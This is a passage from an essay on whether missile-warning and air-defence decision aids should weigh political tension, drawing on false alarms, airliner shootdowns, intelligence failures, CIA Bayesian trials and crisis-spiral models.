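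The two readings rest on different theories of how a nuclear war would begin. If the United States was waiting for a chance to destroy the Soviet leadership without warning, hostile speeches and new missiles were signs that an attack was approaching. But Podvig writes that Soviet planners generally expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. On that theory, the important fact about 26 September was that neither was under way, despite the real tension.

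Someone would have to choose a theory of how wars start before a decision aid could use "high tension" to adjust its estimate, because the same week of news could make an alarm more believable under one theory and less believable under another.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles draws instead on knowledge of the adversary's likely war plans, which does not change from week to week. In Bayes' rule, it lowers the likelihood ratio and does not change the prior. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, an alarm in a crisis gave a 50% chance of attack. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, and that false alarms showing five missiles are as common as the false alarms in that example. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10,000 to 100, and the chance of attack falls from 50% to 1%.

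A machine could apply this rule as easily as Petrov did, if its programmers had thought of it. But the machine would then also dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles, perhaps one intended to kill the leadership or blind the radars.

Petrov later said that he had thought the odds were "50/50". If so, politics and missile numbers had not persuaded him that the alarm was false, and his report was more definite than his belief. Bläsius and Siekmann write that he hoped for a false alarm and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. A person deciding whether to launch should consider those deaths, but Petrov's job was to assess the alarm. An officer who thinks an attack is as likely as not and reports "false" has made part of the leaders' decision for them. The result was good in this case, but an officer who feared a missed attack more than a mistaken war could report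 a real attack on the same evidence.

### A letter that did not arrive

In January 1995 the political context was very reassuring. The year before, Russia had agreed with both the United States and Britain that they would no longer aim their missiles at each other. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was much larger than any earlier rocket from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. On the Russian radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border, it looked like a Trident missile launched from an American submarine.

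Friendly relations did not prevent the alarm. According to Chatham House, the Russians considered whether the rocket might be meant to disable their radars with an electromagnetic pulse ahead of a larger attack. An American submarine had collided with a Russian one in Arctic waters in 1993, which may have made the radar crew more likely to see a threat.

Nobody has shown how much good relations helped the officers dismiss the alarm. Blair and Podvig doubt the story that President Yeltsin considered a launch that day, and the early reports were unreliable. The Russian news agency Interfax announced that missile defences had intercepted the rocket, although Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. The officers also had technical reasons to doubt the alarm. The rocket was alone and heading toward the North Pole, and the satellites watching the American missile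 fields were working normally.

On 21 December, Norway had sent its neighbours a letter giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and the possible dates. Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the letter never reached the radar crew. With the letter, the crew would have known what they were looking at, whereas a general belief that the West was friendly could only make an attack seem improbable.

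### What the *Vincennes* recorded and what its crew reported

The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is unusually good evidence because the ship recorded its sensor data second by second, which let investigators compare the data with the crew's statements.

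The *Vincennes* was in the Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war, when American warships were protecting tankers. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by airliners. The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when flight 655 took off from there, 27 minutes late, and flew toward the ship.

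Captain William Rogers later listed his reasons for considering the aircraft hostile. At least four were unrelated to its behavior: the arrival of the F-14s, the holiday warning, a forecast of more attacks after a recent Iraqi victory, and the Iranian fighters that had flown during a sea battle in April. Bläsius and Siekmann warn more generally that when an alarm coincides with other events, people look for a causal link and may accept the alarm as real if they find a plausible one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the flight "logically appeared" to be connected with the gun battle.

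The first mistake, however, seems to have come from equipment. An operator interrogated the aircraft's transponder, which identifies it by sending a code, but left his device aimed at the airport area. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and most of the crew accepted this. One man jumped up and suggested it was a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

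| | Ship's recorded data at launch | Ship's report after the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian code only | Military code used by F-14s, plus a civilian code |

Crew members told Rogers the correct altitude until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then an operator began to report, eventually shouting, that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude available on his console but did not check it. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening may misperceive data that do not fit.

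*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical branch, offers a more mechanical explanation. The ship's computer had changed flight 655's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet descending toward an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about track 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots. The recorded data partly support this, because they show an aircraft numbered 4474 about 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. If Cox is right, Rogers received accurate information about the wrong plane, and political expectations are less to blame for that part of the mistake. Both explanations could be true, because people who expected an attack had little reason to question a report that fit that expectation.

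Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's combat data system. His superiors differed somewhat on how much the mistaken final report of a descending aircraft mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because the sensors offered no clear proof that the plane was not an F-14. An attacking pilot could use a civilian code as a disguise, and even without the F-14 label the ship would have treated the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile".

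A second American ship, the frigate *Sides*, offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It was also in the strait, had the same intelligence warnings, and had heard the *Vincennes* call the aircraft an F-14. Its captain, David Carlson, aimed a missile radar at the plane to see whether the pilot would react, but he did not. According to Cox, Carlson saw that the plane was climbing and emitting no fighter radar signals, and judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

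Rogers was in a gun battle and the plane was coming toward him, while Carlson expected it to pass at a safe distance. Carlson also used context. The investigation lists precedent and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships among his reasons. So the case of the *Sides* shows that the warnings did not force anyone to conclude that the plane was a fighter, but it does not show that Carlson ignored them.

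### Flight 752

Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defences were expecting a response. Bläsius and Siekmann think the missile crew probably gave this context too much weight. They suggest that a machine might have done better, because the size of the radar signal would presumably have been evidence that the aircraft was not a cruise missile. A machine might also have had time to check flight plans.

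Iran's Civil Aviation Organization also blamed the radar's set-up. It reported that the crew had moved the missile launcher and failed to realign its radar, so the bearings were wrong by 107 degrees and the airliner appeared to be in a different direction and on a different course. The crew tried to report the target, but the operator fired without receiving an answer from the coordination centre. This is Iran's account of a mistake by its own forces, and Canada criticised the final report as incomplete.

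If the account is correct, software using that radar's data would have started with the same false course. The misalignment would not have changed the size of the signal, so Bläsius and Siekmann's first point could still hold. Their second is less certain, because software that compared the radar track with flight plans would have looked for an airliner in the wrong place. It might have found no match and treated the object as more suspicious.

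### Whether the sensors alone would have done better

Iran Air 655 is the strongest case for leaving politics out. The recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and people introduced much of the false information. But the ship's equipment could not identify the type of aircraft, and Crowe stressed that nobody had ever claimed it could. A rule based only on the data would still have needed a way to treat an unidentified plane that was approaching and did not answer the radio.

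For the nuclear alarms, the answer depends on which sensor output the rule would use. In 1960 the alarm level indicated an attack, but the impact points were missing, which suggested an error. In 1983 the satellites' algorithm reported an attack that no radar confirmed. Dual phenomenology would have kept that alarm from being declared an attack, with no need for political judgement, but it would have required waiting for the radars. It would have done the same for the Norwegian rocket, provided the satellites reported no launch. A system that accepted the first automatic assessment would therefore have done worse than the officers in 1983, but one that waited for the sensors to agree would probably have done as well.

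The Korean airliner is harder to fit into this comparison. The controllers had mixed up two radar tracks, so their sensor data were already wrong. The pilot's report of flashing lights might have corrected the mistake, but it did not change their minds.

In several of these cases, a routine administrative fact would have been more useful than politics or another look at the screen. Examples are the Norwegian letter and the timetable aboard the *Vincennes*. According to Cox, a sailor checked the timetable for flight 655 and reported that no such flight existed, partly because the room was dark, the plane was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. A computer could do this check reliably if it had the timetable and the actual departure time. Such information is context in the broad sense, but it identifies a particular object, and people can verify and use it without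 a theory of what the adversary intends.

### What cases chosen for their outcome cannot prove

All three alarms of a nuclear attack were dismissed, in both tense and calm years, and all three airliners were shot down in tense periods. The effect of politics therefore cannot be separated from the difference between the jobs of firing on a threat and warning of one. A ship's captain or a missile crew can fire within minutes, on their own authority or with one superior's consent, and may lose their lives by waiting. A missile-warning officer passes a judgement to superiors, who would have to start a nuclear war. For example, in September 1983 Soviet forces believed one false threat and rejected another.

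Three dismissals are also too few to show that officers can be relied on. If officers believed such alarms half the time, three dismissals in a row would happen one time in eight. The three are not a random sample either, because historians remember them for being frightening and for not leading to war. Almost nothing is public about whether politics affected the officers' judgements in NORAD's hundreds of other conferences on possible threats. There is also no count of the aircraft that American ships in the Gulf challenged and let pass, such as the Iranian F-14 that the cruiser *Halsey* warned away the day before flight 655 was shot down.

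The reasons people give afterwards are uncertain evidence too. The 1983 alarm became public only in the 1990s, and by the time Petrov explained his thinking, everyone knew he had been right. Several of the *Vincennes* crew were very confident that the plane had been at 7,800 feet just before they fired. According to the recorded data, it had climbed through that altitude minutes before the launch and fell back through it only after the missiles hit. Some of the crew may therefore have misremembered when they saw that number, which could have come from the plane's climb or its fall.

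None of the six alarms was a real attack, so any habit of disbelief would have looked wise in all of them. The opposite error, underestimating a real threat, had happened in the Gulf a year before flight 655, when an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was not regarded as an enemy, and the crew had tracked the jet without treating it as a serious threat. The US Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait for an attacker to fire first, and Fogarty counted the memory of the *Stark* among the pressures on Rogers.

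## What studies of intelligence analysis show about prior beliefs

For a warning system to weigh political context, someone has to quantify that context before the alarm sounds. Intelligence analysts are the obvious choice, since they already write strategic warnings and usually know the adversary best. Historians have studied analysts' failures closely, and psychologists have scored thousands of their judgements.

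### Attacks that a firm expectation hid

Shortly after seven on the morning of 7 December 1941, two army privates in Hawaii saw more than 50 aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away. One of them tested the set for faults, found none and reported the contact. *Bolt Out of the Blue* (Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, War on the Rocks, 2018) recounts that headquarters told him the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. A dozen B-17s were due from California that morning. Less than an hour later, Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor.

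Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, found the same pattern throughout the months before the attack. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she called a clue to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory information around it noise. American officials had many signals, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. But they also had signs of a Japanese move against Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union, and the clues pointing to Hawaii stood out only afterwards. The army commander in Hawaii responded to a war warning by guarding against sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together, which made them easier to bomb. The navy's misreading of the Japanese carriers' radio silence, which Blum and Paté-Cornell modelled, also fits this pattern.

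In 1973, Israeli military intelligence relied on a belief that became known as "the conception". Its analysts thought Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The belief came from good sources and was probably correct until late 1972, when President Sadat decided to fight a limited war without those weapons.

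That spring, Egypt appeared to be preparing an attack. Israel's chief of staff ordered costly precautions, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, judged war unlikely. No war came, so Zeira looked right. In early October, he attributed a new Egyptian build-up to an exercise and a Syrian one to fear of Israel. He still rated war unlikely after Soviet families began leaving both countries. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the intelligence failure on persistent faith in the conception.

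The Israeli military's inquiries into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, published in February 2025, described a similar belief. Intelligence officers had assumed for years that Hamas was deterred and preferred to keep governing Gaza. They had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for a mass assault, known as "Jericho Wall", but thought Hamas was incapable of carrying it out. The night before the attack, they noticed unusual signs, such as the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, and found harmless explanations for them.

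In all three cases the prior was badly wrong, and people then used it to explain away evidence that might have corrected it. But these cases are famous because an attack came. Nobody holds an inquiry when a firm expectation of peace prevents a needless mobilisation. Zlotnick pointed out that the situation usually changes little in a week, so an analyst who always predicts no attack will nearly always be right.

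### When it is reasonable to trust an expectation

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer for more than 25 years, traced such mistakes to ordinary psychology. People need more evidence to recognise something they do not expect than something they do, and their first impressions are slow to change. The best-known version of his argument is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA collection of articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986.

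Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture come slowly into focus. Those who started with a very blurred picture needed it to become clearer before they recognised it than those who started with a less blurred one, because they had formed wrong guesses early and stuck to them. An analyst who follows a crisis from its first vague reports is in the same position, so a newcomer may notice a change sooner than the expert.

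Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, agreed that people fit new information to what they already believe. But in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) he argued that this is often rational, because nobody could interpret ambiguous evidence without prior beliefs. Scientists also set aside odd results that conflict with a well-supported theory. Jervis added that people who turn out to be right are often no more open-minded than those who are wrong. Zeira, for example, used much the same reasoning when he was right in spring and when he was wrong in October.

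Jervis returned to the problem in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), which examines the mistaken American estimate of 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He thought the belief was reasonable given Iraq's past behaviour, but the analysts overstated how much the recent evidence supported it. They did not realise how much their existing belief had made that evidence convincing. Readers of the estimate could not tell how much of the conclusion came from new reports and how much from what the analysts already thought plausible.

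Bayes' rule can help show when relying on a prior stops being reasonable. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 1% and then receives ten independent reports, each twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. The first report raises the chance only to about 2%, so staying calm is reasonable. But all ten together multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the chance to about 91%. An analyst who explains away each report and then forgets it will still be at 1% after the tenth. Real reports are seldom independent, so the correct figure would usually be lower, but finding it still requires keeping a running total of the evidence.

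### The CIA's experiments with Bayes' rule

The CIA ran trials to see whether a formula could combine evidence better than people do. Experiments at the University of Michigan had suggested that people were better at judging single pieces of evidence than at adding them up. In one, participants read a series of events and judged how much more likely each was if war was imminent. When these judgements together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, participants typically put the odds at 2 to 1, and when they implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, participants put them at about 6 to 1. *A Theorem for Prediction* (Zlotnick, 1967) describes these results and the first CIA trial.

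The test replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The starting odds, for January 1962, were ten to one against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. It had never sent such missiles to any foreign country, and aerial photographs had failed to confirm any of more than 200 reports of missiles on the island. The CIA then added the later evidence piece by piece, with an allowance for unreliable sources:

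posterior odds = prior odds × *L*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio, and *r* is the probability that the report is accurate. For instance, sources claimed that a Cuban leader had compared NATO's bases around the Soviet Union to a belt and said that Cuba would be its "buckle" in September. For this report, *L* was 1.5 and *r* was 0.5, so it multiplied the odds by only 1.22.

The odds against missiles fell to three to one by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. The mid-September odds agreed with the intelligence estimate published at the time, which had judged the missiles unlikely, but the calculation also showed how quickly the odds were changing. However, the people who chose the ratios in 1967 knew that the missiles had been there, and the result depended heavily on the starting odds. All the evidence together multiplied the odds of missiles by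 ten, so analysts who started at 100 to one against would have ended at ten to one against, even with the crisis about to begin.

Zlotnick saw this as a general problem. The CIA had collected a great deal about Cuba, but few separate pieces of evidence remained once analysts combined reports of the same event. He thought the best an analyst could do might be to report how far the evidence had moved the odds since the starting date, and leave the starting odds open to argument.

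### Six analysts and a war that did not happen

Charles Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972) describes a fairer test, conducted during a live crisis. In August 1969, after clashes on the Chinese border, several American intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. The CIA asked six senior analysts from six offices for the probability of an attack in September. Two said 20%, and the others said 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

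Each week the analysts gave a new estimate in the usual way and listed the events that had influenced them, such as the absence of a call-up of Soviet reservists. The lists were merged and duplicates removed. For every event, each analyst then estimated the probability that it had really happened, how likely it would be if an attack was coming, and how likely it would be if none was. A version of Bayes' rule turned these judgements into a second estimate.

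For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimate was always below the intuitive one. Since no attack came, Fisk counted this as a success for the method, but any method that produced lower numbers would also have done better than intuition. For the sixth analyst, who had started at 85%, the Bayesian estimate was always above the intuitive one, so the method made the least accurate forecast even less accurate.

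The starting estimates are more revealing for missile warning. Suppose China had owned the radar from the earlier worked example, in which an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 10,000. A 20% chance of attack, spread evenly over September, is 1 in 7,200 for each half-hour. After one alarm, an analyst who had started at 20% should have put the chance of an attack at 58%, and one who had started at 85% should have put it at 86%. No attack took place that month, yet after a single false alarm, an analyst with any of the six starting estimates should have thought an attack more likely than not.

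The clearest benefit Fisk found was record-keeping. Before the experiment, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, the figures showed that one analyst considered Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's September visit to Peking irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign that war would not come. Fisk called the method an "accounting system" and did not claim that it produced better forecasts.

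### Why the method faded

The CIA later used the method in regular reports. Nicholas Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976), described panels that assessed the risk of a North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet war and an Arab-Israeli war. In the Arab-Israeli study, analysts generally began with a 70% to 95% chance of no major hostilities within 30 days. The evidence was often weak. In Schweitzer's sample calculation, an Israeli minister says that the country has an economy of war and scarcity. An analyst judges that the minister would be 99% likely to say this if Israel were planning an attack and 80% likely if it were not, so the estimated chance of an attack rises from 10% to 12%.

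The calculations moved toward "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did, and no hostilities of the kind the panels were assessing occurred. Schweitzer acknowledged that the method's predictive value would be hard to judge until an attack came. Zlotnick had expected this difficulty, because researchers cannot choose in advance the crises that will surprise everyone.

The method also had practical problems. The reports were at least three days old when readers received them, and Schweitzer thought the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis. As the 30-day window moved forward, the panels dropped stale evidence and started again from their intuitive priors, which they revised from time to time. A few analysts adjusted their ratios to get the answer they wanted. The coordinators mostly solved this by removing names from the Bayesian charts and letting people sign a separate chart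 of their hunches.

*Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (Heuer, 1978) explains why academic methods remained a small part of the CIA's work. The agency's director, William Colby, suggested the Bayesian project, and his support persuaded reluctant offices to help. Analysts were usually sceptical of the unfamiliar methods or hostile to them. They saw each crisis as unique and disliked any model that made them ignore what they knew about it. Even so, most later called the work worthwhile.

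No full account of the method's decline is public, but a related trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency offers some clues. In 1976 the agency began putting percentages on its judgements. It surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the figures. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) attributes the end of the practice mainly to the departure of the officials who had pushed for it. Many other readers were indifferent, and some analysts feared that a percentage would look more precise than the evidence allowed. A warning system that needed a new prior every day would depend on an institution to keep producing such estimates through years in which nothing happened.

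### How well analysts' probabilities match events

More recent research has scored analysts on ordinary forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50%. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting.

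The Canadian analysts were also underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they had said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The bias was larger for difficult questions and for questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear, but treating those forecasts less favourably made little difference to the overall score.

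*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports the opposite bias, overconfidence, in a much larger sample. 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

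The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. The Canadian analysts wrote considered reports on a region they knew, while the officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions quickly, often outside their own field. Specialists who set a prior in advance would be working more like the Canadian analysts, and an officer who adjusts a score for politics in the few minutes after an alarm would be working more like the surveyed officials.

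The two biases require opposite corrections. One of the Canadian forecasts gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The table treats that 10% as the chance of a missile attack, spreads it evenly over the six months and adds one alarm from the radar in the worked example.

| How the 10% forecast is treated | Chance of attack in six months | Chance of attack after one alarm |
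|---|---|---|
| Accepted as written | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with Mandel and Barnes's formula | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Corrected and rounded to the unit's own scale | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced by the rate found in the 2025 survey | 32% | 27% |

The third row is the most troubling. Mandel and Barnes showed that rounding the corrected forecasts to the nearest step on the unit's scale barely reduced their accuracy, and rounding is a sensible simplification for ordinary policy questions. But in a warning system, it would create a prior of zero, which no alarm could change. Schweitzer's panels had to replace every zero with a very small number for the same reason.

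Calibration studies can show whether analysts distinguish 10% from 30%, but a scale whose lowest step above zero is 10% is too coarse to show whether they can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million. That is the difference between crisis and calm in the worked example.

### Base rates and structured techniques

A good prior doesn't help if people ignore it when the alarm sounds. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and the classic demonstration uses a hypothetical breast cancer test. In the example, 1% of women who attend routine screening have the disease. The test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a nearly 8% chance of having cancer, but 95 of 100 physicians in one study gave answers roughly ten times too high.

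Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, argues that another cause of such errors may be that people often confuse the probability of a positive test result given a disease with the probability of the disease given a positive result. In missile warning, an officer who knew that the radar detects nearly every real attack would make this mistake by concluding that nearly every alarm is real.

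Mandel gave 43 Canadian trainee analysts eight probability problems, a short lesson in drawing the numbers as a tree of cases, and then eight similar problems. Before the lesson, the probabilities they gave to two alternatives added up to 91% on average, when they should have added up to 100%. Afterwards they added up to 99%, a large effect by the usual standards (partial eta squared 0.14). The share of trainees who always chose the alternative they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%.

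The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment had no untrained comparison group, so practice could explain some of it. Every problem also used a prior of 50%. The experiment therefore shows that analysts can learn to combine numbers more consistently, but not that they would use a prior of 1 in 10 million correctly.

Intelligence agencies more often teach structured techniques, or step-by-step procedures for organising evidence. In the best known, Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst compares each piece of evidence with several explanations and looks for the explanation that the evidence contradicts least. Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it with 50 analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Those who had learned the technique were slightly less accurate than those who had not. It was much more effective to correct each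 analyst's probabilities statistically so that they added up properly and then average them across analysts, which cut the mean error by 61%.

Averaging several analysts' estimates would also have lowered the 85% figure in 1969, since the mean of the six was 37.5%. But averaging helps only if the analysts' mistakes differ. The Israeli analysts of 1973 largely shared one belief, so an average would have preserved it. Most intelligence organisations could not detect such a bias because they do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

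### Machine forecasts as priors

A computer can produce a new forecast every hour without fatigue. Statistical systems such as VIEWS, developed by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, already forecast deaths in armed conflict for each country and month. Language models can also forecast political events. *ForecastBench*, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with people on questions that include armed conflict. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

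Language models may help human analysts as well. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024), 29 German soldiers had 30 minutes to analyse a poison-gas attack in Syria from 50 news reports. The 14 with AI search and summaries did clearly better than the 15 without, and were no more confident in their answers. The researchers also found that the tools had limits when information was ambiguous or contradictory, as evidence about an adversary's intentions usually is.

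Success on such tests does not make a machine's prior for nuclear attack trustworthy. Civil wars and border clashes provide thousands of cases to learn from, but great powers have rarely fought each other directly since 1945, and none has fired nuclear missiles at another. If no attack comes, the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who always says 1 in 10 million from one who always says 1 in 10,000, since both score zero to seven decimal places. These are the calm and crisis priors of the worked example, and they lead to very different conclusions after an alarm.

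The historical record rules out only the highest estimates of the risk of nuclear attack, and more computing power cannot make up for the missing data. The United States has gone 77 years without a nuclear attack since the first Soviet test in 1949. By the usual 95% standard, that is compatible with a risk of up to about 4% a year, or 1 in 450,000 for each half-hour, which is more than twenty times the calm prior in the worked example. There is even less evidence about the risk during crises. If the risk during the Cuban missile crisis had been 1 in 10,000 per half-hour, there would still have been a 94% chance of no attack in 13 days.

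### The danger of expecting a slow build-up

Another objection to lowering the prior in calm times is that an enemy planning a surprise attack would choose such a time and might help to create it. Nuño and Standley, in War on the Rocks, argue that American nuclear forces already suffer from a "presumption of a slow build-up to war". In their exercises, political friction generally leads to a higher alert, extra staff arrive, the political situation collapses, and the simulated missiles follow. Planners script these exercises months ahead, and participants rearrange their schedules to take part.

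Many operators therefore do not believe an attack would come without warning, even though they practise for one. Nuño, a naval officer with experience in nuclear command and control, and Standley, who managed research on detecting nuclear explosions from space, expect that disbelief to cause delay. They also describe how an enemy could exploit it, for example by persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite, or by causing false alarms beforehand so that operators would hesitate to report a real one.

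The worked example supports part of this argument. With the calm prior, the screen would show only a 9% chance of attack even if a real surprise attack triggered both the radar and an independent satellite. A decision aid could be perfectly calibrated over thousands of years of calm and still misjudge the one event it was built to detect. If an enemy knew the formula, friendly diplomacy would become more useful as cover for an attack, so using the formula could make the calm prior less accurate.

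But a higher prior would also make false alarms more believable. If officers raised their prior for an attack in calm times a hundredfold to guard against surprise, one radar alarm would imply a 9% chance of attack. At the radar's illustrative error rate, such alarms would come nearly twice a year, and almost all would be false.

Nuño and Standley's main remedy for the operators is to let commanders depart from the script and to have a "red team", a group playing the enemy, stage surprise attacks with false information and computer intrusions. This does not require a different prior. Such exercises could also reveal how officers treat an alarm that contradicts the political news, which neither the CIA's trials nor the calibration studies measured.

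## How weighing tension can feed a crisis spiral

A government that thinks an attack has become more likely usually takes precautions, such as recalling crews from leave, dispersing its bombers or sending more submarines to sea. The adversary detects some of these precautions through satellites and spies, which gives its analysts a new reason to expect an attack. If the adversary then takes precautions of its own, the first government may see them as proof that it was right to worry.

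In a crisis spiral, each side's precautions raise the other side's fear of attack. This complicates the use of political context in a warning system because a government's own alerts can create part of the context that its analysts then treat as evidence.

### Schelling's burglar and Bracken's coupled alerts

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a fight that neither wanted. He imagined a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar will, and the burglar, knowing this, may shoot first.

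Schelling found that such fears do not build up if both players simply calculate their best move, an argument he reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and simultaneous attacks are worth nothing to either. Each player also has a 20% chance of attacking by accident or irrationally, and both know it. A player who tries to keep the peace can then expect 0.64, while one who attacks can expect 0.4, so both hold back. Each player's chance of attacking stays at 20%, however long they think about each other's fears. If one player's chance of an irrational attack passes 50%, the other does better by attacking first, and both attack at once.

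The result changes if fear makes a player more likely to attack by mistake. A nervous burglar behaves this way, but Schelling showed that a calm government with an imperfect warning system can too. When an attack seems more likely, it makes sense for the government to demand less evidence before responding, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and attack in error. The adversary then has more to fear, so it lowers its own standard of evidence. NORAD's crisis formula lowered the standard in this way by accepting a single sensor once intelligence had given a warning.

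Both governments end up in more danger than if they had kept requiring strong evidence of an attack. In the simplest version of Schelling's model, where they are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical warning systems, they would be safest with no warning systems. But he saw that an agreement to be less sensitive to warnings would be hard to enforce, because neither government can observe how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency.

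Paul Bracken described a similar danger in real military organisations in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). Each superpower used its sensors and intelligence services to monitor the other's forces so closely that, in his view, the two alert systems had become one coupled system. An alert on one side could set off an alert on the other, which the first side would then detect. Bracken compared this to the mobilisations of 1914, when military timetables moved faster than politicians could act.

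### A simple model of the loop

The following model is only illustrative. Suppose that bad news raises side A's fear of attack by one unit. Side B sees A's precautions, and its fear rises by a fraction *g* of A's rise. A then sees B's precautions, and its fear rises by a further *g*². If this continues, the total rise in A's fear is

1 + *g*² + *g*⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *g*²)

The loop multiplies the original shock by 1.3 if *g* is 0.5 and by 5.3 if *g* is 0.9. The multiplier grows without limit as *g* approaches 1. Schelling's model of two warning systems has the same structure, with a denominator of 1 minus the product of the two sides' response rates.

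Fear can be measured in powers of ten of the odds of attack. The table starts with the calm prior from the earlier example, 1 in 10 million per half-hour, and adds bad news that makes an attack seem ten times as likely. The last column adds one alarm from the same radar, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000.

| *g* | Multiplier | A's prior after the spiral | A's posterior after one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
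| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 in 460,000 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1 in 17,000 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1 in 56 | 99% |

The bad news and the radar are the same in every row. In the last row, a single alarm is enough to reach the illustrative launch threshold of 99%.

Some of A's extra fear may be justified, since an adversary with frightened leaders and forces on alert is more likely to attack by mistake. But A may also be treating a reaction to its own behaviour as independent evidence. Suppose B would raise its alert level 90% of the time before an attack, and in 1% of ordinary weeks. An unprompted alert has a likelihood ratio of 90. If A has just raised its alert level, B might raise its own in response 80% of the time even with no attack planned, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. A decision aid with no information about A's forces would still use a ratio of 90.

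*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the independent President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that many American officials said they could not match secret American military activity in the 1980s with Soviet activity that might have been a response to it.

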